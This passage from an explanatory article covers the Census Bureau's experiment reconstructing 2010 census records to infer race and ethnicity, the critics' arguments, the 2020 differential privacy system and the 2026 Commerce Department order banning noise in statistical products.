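These totals include many people whose race an attacker could have guessed from the neighbourhood. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents were White in 2020, so a guess that a particular resident is White will probably be right even if that resident never answered the census. Abowd and colleagues therefore looked separately at 3.4 million people whom such a guess would usually get wrong. Each lived in a block with only one possible reconstruction, was the only person there of their sex and age group, and did not have the block's most common combination of race and ethnicity.

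With the accurate list, the attacker found a matching record for 2.42 million of the 3.4 million people and inferred the right race and ethnicity for 2.30 million, which is 95% of those matched and 68% of the whole group. The paper's abstract incorrectly applies the 95% to all 3.4 million. The attacker found no match for the other roughly 1 million because swapping had left no record of the right sex and age group in their block. Swapping therefore protected some of the people it was meant for, but most of them remained exposed.

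### Would guessing have worked as well?

The Bureau announced its first results in 2019. In 2022 Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, demographers at the University of Minnesota, compared the experiment to a clinical trial without a control group, because the Bureau had not worked out how many matches would occur by chance. If 160 combinations of age and sex were equally common, an invented person would match at least one resident of a 100-person block nearly half the time. Ruggles and Van Riper simulated invented people and concluded that chance could explain most of the Bureau's matches.

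Abowd and colleagues reply that this simulation exaggerates the role of chance by letting many invented people match the same resident, while their own method uses each record only once. Chance could also play little part in getting sex and age group right, since the published tables give the exact numbers. This is a good answer for those characteristics, but the critics were right to ask for a control group for race and ethnicity. The later paper included two control groups.

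Paul Francis, one of the designers of Diffix, made a related objection in 2022. He inferred people's race and ethnicity from the 2020 census, which the Bureau had protected with differential privacy, by assuming that everyone belonged to the largest group in their block. This worked better than the Bureau's attack on the 2010 data and required only an address. In his view, the Bureau had mistaken an ordinary use of census tables, learning about neighbourhoods, for an attack. He did not conclude that the 2020 census was unsafe.

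The table below compares the attack with two ways of guessing. One always picks the block's most common combination of race and ethnicity, and the other picks a combination at random, weighted by its share of the block's population. Each cell shows how often the attacker's inferences were right.

| People and attacker's list | Rebuilt records | Most common combination | Random, in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
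| Everyone, commercial list | 41.2% | 45.9% | 39.9% |
| Everyone, accurate list | 77.9% | 76.6% | 66.3% |
| The 3.4 million, accurate list | 95.2% | 2.5% | 20.2% |
| Those in the same group on the commercial list | 95.4% | 3.3% | 20.9% |

The first two rows support the critics, since for the population as a whole the attack was hardly more accurate than assuming that people resemble their neighbours, and with the commercial list it was less accurate. The last two rows support the Bureau. The attack could be so accurate for these people only if their own answers were in the tables.

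The 2.5% isn't a fair baseline, since Abowd and colleagues selected people for whom that guess fails. The 20% is fairer, but it may still be too low for an attacker who knows names, because surnames often indicate ethnicity. Abowd and colleagues didn't use names in either the attack or the baselines. A guess based on names would narrow the gap but probably not close it.

The problem extends beyond this group. About 24 million people in blocks with fewer than 100 residents differed from their block's most common combination. For them, the attack was right more than half the time, and at least 33 percentage points more often than random guessing in proportion to each combination's share of the block.

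Krishnamurty Muralidhar argued in 2022, and again with Josep Domingo-Ferrer in 2023, that reconstruction is harder than the Bureau suggested because many different sets of records can fit the same tables. They also stressed that a rebuilt record does not identify anyone. On the first point, the search for the two most different solutions showed that only one set of records fits the tables for 97 million people, and it limits the possible error for everyone else. The second point is correct, but the 2.3 million correct inferences came from rebuilding records and then identifying the people in them.

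In 2024 Ruggles argued that the Bureau's new programme had failed because it added error to nearly every statistic below state level to prevent a harm that nobody had shown to be real. The 2.3 million people are less than 1% of the population, and many of them would not mind if others learned their race from the census. Abowd and colleagues chose race and ethnicity only as an illustration, and say that a similar attack could reveal that a couple is of the same sex, that a child is adopted or that a household has more people than its lease allows. They did not carry out those attacks, but the method would need little change. The Bureau therefore had good reason not to use the 2010 protections again, whether or not it chose the right replacement.

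### How the 2020 system adds noise

For the 2020 census, the Bureau added random numbers from a whole-number version of the normal distribution to counts for the nation, states, counties, tracts, groups of blocks and single blocks. Working down from the largest areas, it then adjusted the noisy counts so that none was negative and the counts for smaller areas added up to those for larger ones. It kept a few figures exact, including the population of each state. This process produced a file of artificial person records, which the Bureau used to make its tables.

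The tables for drawing electoral districts had a privacy budget of ρ = 2.56 for data about people, or ε = 17.14 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Housing data brought the total to ε = 19.61. An ε of 17 puts almost no limit on what an informed adversary could learn, but under the tighter bound for Gaussian noise, an attacker who starts with even odds on a yes/no fact can be right at most about 87% of the time. The more detailed tables of age and sex that followed used additional budget for the same people.

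Abowd and colleagues applied the 2020 system, with the settings for those detailed tables, to the 2010 data and repeated their attack. They also tested two simpler alternatives, one that swapped 5% of all homes and one that swapped 50%. The table shows the results for the 3.4 million people and the accurate list.

| Protection | Inferences attempted | Correct | Accuracy | Correct, as a share of the group |
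|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published in 2010 | 2,418,000 | 2,301,000 | 95% | 68% |
| Swapping 5% of homes | 3,194,000 | 3,111,000 | 97% | 92% |
| Swapping 50% of homes | 2,014,000 | 1,568,000 | 78% | 47% |
| 2020 system | 671,000 | 147,000 | 22% | 4% |

With the 2020 system, the attacker found far fewer matches and was right about as often as someone guessing at random in proportion to the block's population. The results were the same when the attacker used the artificial records directly instead of rebuilding them from tables.

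Swapping did much worse. Even with half of all households swapped, the attacker's inferences were right more than three quarters of the time. The 5% test exposed more people than the method used in 2010 because it did not concentrate its swaps on small blocks. A carefully targeted scheme at some rate between 5% and 50% might have done better than either test.

The experiment shows that the 2020 system stops this attack, which was designed for exact tables. An adaptive attack might do better, since the system's privacy budget is large enough to allow much more leakage than this attack found.

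### What the noise does to small areas

In a block with no Asian residents, noise might change the count to 2 or −2. The Bureau can't publish −2, so it has to raise the count to at least zero. Corrections like this tend to make small groups look larger. Because the Bureau holds the totals for bigger areas nearly fixed, larger groups then look smaller. In one absurd result, reported by *The New York Times* in 2022, the census showed 14 people living in a Chicago block that consists entirely of a bend in the river.

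The next table shows the share of records that match the original answers on block, sex, age group, race and ethnicity. A low share protects people from the attack, but it also means the data describe the block poorly.

| Residents in the block | Rebuilt from 2010 tables | 2020 system | 5% swapped | 50% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 74% | 8% | 95% | 53% |
| 10–49 | 93% | 18% | 94% | 57% |
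| 100–249 | 92% | 39% | 90% | 63% |
| 1,000 or more | 92% | 76% | 91% | 76% |
| All blocks | 92% | 37% | 91% | 63% |

For a single small block, the 2020 system is much less accurate than swapping either 5% or 50% of homes. It is more accurate for larger areas because the Bureau adds noise separately to their counts, so errors in the blocks don't simply add up. Abowd and colleagues report that swapping 50% of homes was far less accurate than the 2020 system on most statistics, while swapping 5% was about as accurate as the published 2010 tables.

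Christopher Kenny and colleagues used test data that the Bureau released in April 2021 to study how the noise would affect redistricting. They found that it could prevent states from drawing districts with equal populations, as the courts require, and that the system tended to undercount areas with a mix of races or political parties. The noise also hardly reduced an analyst's ability to predict people's race from their names and addresses, so they thought it sacrificed accuracy for very little privacy.

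The Bureau replies to the last point that predictions from names and neighbourhoods do not depend on anyone's own census answers. This is sound on privacy but doesn't address the errors in the districts. After the April test, the Bureau reduced the noise by increasing the privacy budget. Two of its statisticians, Tommy Wright and Kyle Irimata, then found the redistricting data reliable for groups of blocks with at least 450 to 499 people. In at least 95% of these areas, the largest racial or ethnic group's share of the population was within five percentage points of its value under swapping. In 2022, an independent comparison by Miranda Christ and colleagues found that differential privacy could be about as useful for redistricting as swapping while protecting privacy better. They also noted that the burden of swapping falls disproportionately on minorities.

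Electoral districts usually contain many blocks, so the 2020 data are probably adequate for most redistricting. They are much less suitable for studying a village or a small minority within a neighbourhood, so Ruggles and Kenny have the stronger case there.

#### Suppression

The Bureau could also have withheld small counts, as it did in 1980. But if a table shows that a block has ten residents, seven White and two Black, and leaves the count of Asian residents blank, anyone can work out that the blank is 1. The publisher must therefore also hide a second count and check that no other table reveals either one.

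Abowd and colleagues tested the 1980 rules on the 2010 redistricting tables. Even without hiding any of those second counts, the rules would have withheld up to 88% of the block-level redistricting tables and 39% of the other block-level tables. States need block-level tables because they build new districts out of blocks, and the Bureau can't know in advance where the boundaries will be.

### The 2026 order

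On 4 June 2026 the order known as DAO 216-26, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), took effect. It applies to everything that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publish, with a few exceptions, and it ranks three kinds of protection:

- Coarsening, which means publishing less detail by rounding, grouping or giving ranges, is the preferred method.
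- Suppression is a last resort, for cases where the law prohibits coarsening or where coarsening would make a product much less accurate or usable.
- Noise infusion, which the order defines as adding random values to certain entries in a dataset, "shall not be used for any statistical product."

The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, published in August, treats swapping and synthetic data as noise infusion, although the definition mentions neither and swapping exchanges real values instead of adding random ones. It says the Bureau will rely solely on coarsening and suppression. The ban therefore covers the methods used in both 2010 and 2020.

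The order gives little argument for the ban. It makes accurate and objective information the department's "primary objective" and says that noise is inconsistent with its policies. The Bureau's article adds that noise had raised concerns that the statistics were less accurate and less trustworthy.

There is a better argument for the order than the one in its text. A coarse statistic is less informative than a noisy one, but it can still be true. If a village has 12 children under five, a coarse figure of "10 to 14" is correct, but a noisy figure of "15" is not. A mayor who knows the village can notice the error and may then stop trusting the rest of the census. The Data Foundation, a non-profit that promotes the use of government data, calls balancing accuracy against confidentiality a legitimate policy choice, but says that evidence about what the methods can do should guide it.

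#### What coarsening can protect

The reconstruction theorems also apply to coarsened counts, because they hold however the publisher produces the errors. Rounding a count to the nearest multiple of 5 changes it by at most 2. If an attacker has 20,000 suitably chosen counts about 10,000 people, and each count is off by at most 2, then by the bound for ordinary counts the attacker gets at most 64 of those people's secret bits wrong.

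This calculation shows that light rounding is not enough in general, but it doesn't show that a rounded census would be unsafe, because census tables are less varied than those counts. Coarsening protects people reliably only if the Bureau publishes far fewer statistics or much broader categories. The 2010 attack gives some idea of how much the Bureau would have to cut, since even without two of the 34 sets of tables, it rebuilt the records of 82.9 million people exactly.

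Damien Desfontaines, a specialist in differential privacy, wrote within a week of the order that taking away useful tools doesn't remove the trade-off between detail and privacy (*Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*). The Association of Public Data Users expects less privacy, less usable data or both (*Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"*, 2026).

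Other objections concern how the department made the decision. The order took effect immediately, without public comment. It also overrides the technical judgement of the statistical agencies, and the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) calls this unprecedented as far as its staff know. *STANDARD DEVIATIONS* (2026), from the Census Project, a coalition of organisations that use census data, reports complaints that the department also bypassed the expert review that normally precedes such a large change in methods. The department wasn't legally required to ask for comments on an internal order, but a review could have compared coarsened tables with noisy ones before the ban took effect.

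At a statisticians' conference in Boston on 2 August, the Bureau's leaders said they were not discontinuing any data products (Hart 2026, *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*). Officials also conceded that the ban would make some data impossible to publish, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*. Both statements can be true, because the Bureau can continue a data product without publishing many of its tables.

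### Effects on the American Community Survey and the 2030 census

The order applies only to new products, so the published 2020 census stays as it is. Most economic indicators already rely on suppression and won't change. The Bureau is looking for alternatives to noise for its county business statistics and many of its household surveys. Some employment statistics will keep their noise for now because agreements with the states that supply the data require it.

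The American Community Survey (ACS), which asks every year about income, health insurance, commuting and other subjects, was the first major product to be delayed. On 4 August the Bureau postponed the 2025 one-year estimates indefinitely while it assessed the order's effects. In a September letter to the Secretary of Commerce, The Census Project (2026) directly blamed the order for the delay and asked the department to resolve the problem, because businesses and local governments use these figures for planning.

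The Bureau released the estimates on 29 October, about seven weeks later than usual. CTData's *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) compared a sample of tables containing small counts with those of the previous four years and found no conclusive evidence that data had disappeared.

This is reassuring, but it was an easy test because the one-year estimates cover areas with at least 65,000 residents, or 20,000 for a few simpler tables, and few people are unique in areas that large. The banned methods may also still partly protect the October tables. The Bureau plans to change the survey's methods gradually, finishing by 2029, and the order lets it keep using internal files that already contain noise if it adds no more.

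The five-year estimates will be a harder test because they include much smaller places. The Census Bureau (2026) said on 4 December that it was working to release them in January 2027.

The Bureau calls census data the hardest to protect because of their scale and detail. It plans to publish a trial 2030 product for comment in mid-2027. States will still want population counts by race for every block, and the law will still require the Bureau to keep individual answers confidential. If the Bureau publishes those counts exactly and without swapping, the sole resident of a block will have less protection than in 2010. If it merges small blocks or withholds their tables, states will have less detail for drawing districts.
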